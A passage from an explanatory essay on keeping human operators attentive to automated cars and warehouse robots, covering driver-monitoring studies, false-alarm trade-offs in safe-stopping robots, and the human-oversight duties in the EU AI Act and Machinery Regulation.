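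Nordhoff cites research in which some drivers deliberately manipulated the steering wheel to make the car register them as attentive. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool this way, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) reports that 27 drivers covered 354,768 miles over 14 months with a level 2 system that monitored them, and were highly responsive to its reminders. This test was much longer than the Tesla trial, but a quick response to a reminder does not measure attention between reminders.

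The annoyance to drivers seems manageable. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten owners whose cars had a camera-based warning system kept it on most or all of the time. Lockouts are less popular. In the survey behind IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, a slim majority of the Tesla and Cadillac owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating, but most respondents said lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew the purpose. Checks can also interfere with driving. Some Tesla users whom Nordhoff interviewed had accidentally switched off the automation by applying the wrong amount of force to the wheel.

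A warehouse could easily repeat the carmakers' mistake. If an arm paused unless Ben pressed a button every five minutes, he would learn to press the button without looking up. A question about which item the arm had just packed would be harder to answer without watching, but it would interrupt his labelling more.

### Robots that reach a safe state by themselves

All these remedies are meant to keep a person ready to intervene. Designers can instead try to make intervention less urgent by having the robot put itself in a safe state, where it can wait for help without causing harm. This is feasible if such a state exists, the robot can detect when it needs to enter it, and the robot can still reach it after part of the robot has failed. A warehouse arm can often meet these conditions with brakes that hold it still and a gripper that keeps hold of the load when the power fails.

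Stopping is not always safe. Mueller and colleagues note that some cars respond to an unresponsive driver by slowing to a crawl or stopping in their lane, where other vehicles could hit them. Reaching the hard shoulder would be safer, but the car would need working sensors, steering and brakes to get there. A level 4 car must be able to make itself safe without relying on its passengers. A surgical robot may have no safe state that lasts more than a few minutes, because somebody has to finish the operation. Surgeons therefore need to keep their manual skills even if the robot can stop perfectly.

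A robot also cannot stop for an error that it hasn't detected, and making it more cautious leads to unnecessary stops. Suppose a camera stops the arm for 95% of wrong items and 1% of correct ones. If the arm makes 1,000 picks a day and picks the wrong item once in 10,000 times, it would stop about ten times a day. Only about one stop in 106, or one roughly every ten or eleven days, would involve a wrong item. After dozens of false alarms, a worker might restart the arm without looking in the box. Uber's one-second braking delay was also a response to false alarms.

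Safe stopping gives the operator more time, so a slow takeover is much less dangerous. She still has to notice errors that the robot misses, work out why it stopped and decide whether to restart it. Failure training and practice by hand still help with those tasks, but she no longer has to stay alert every second.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since many of the students who had received only a warning overlooked the first missed alarm. The Act separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training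 and authority. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 applies to a robot only if the Act classes its AI as high-risk.

Safety standards for industrial robots, such as ISO 10218, deal mainly with preventing injury, for example through stop functions and limits on speed and force. For autonomous mobile machines with a remote supervisor, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation goes further by covering the supervisor's ability to understand the situation as well as the means to stop the machine. The supervisor must receive enough information for a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and an alert when a dangerous situation requires intervention. But even if the manufacturer provides an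 excellent display and alert, the employer could still assign a supervisor who has never practised responding to an alert.
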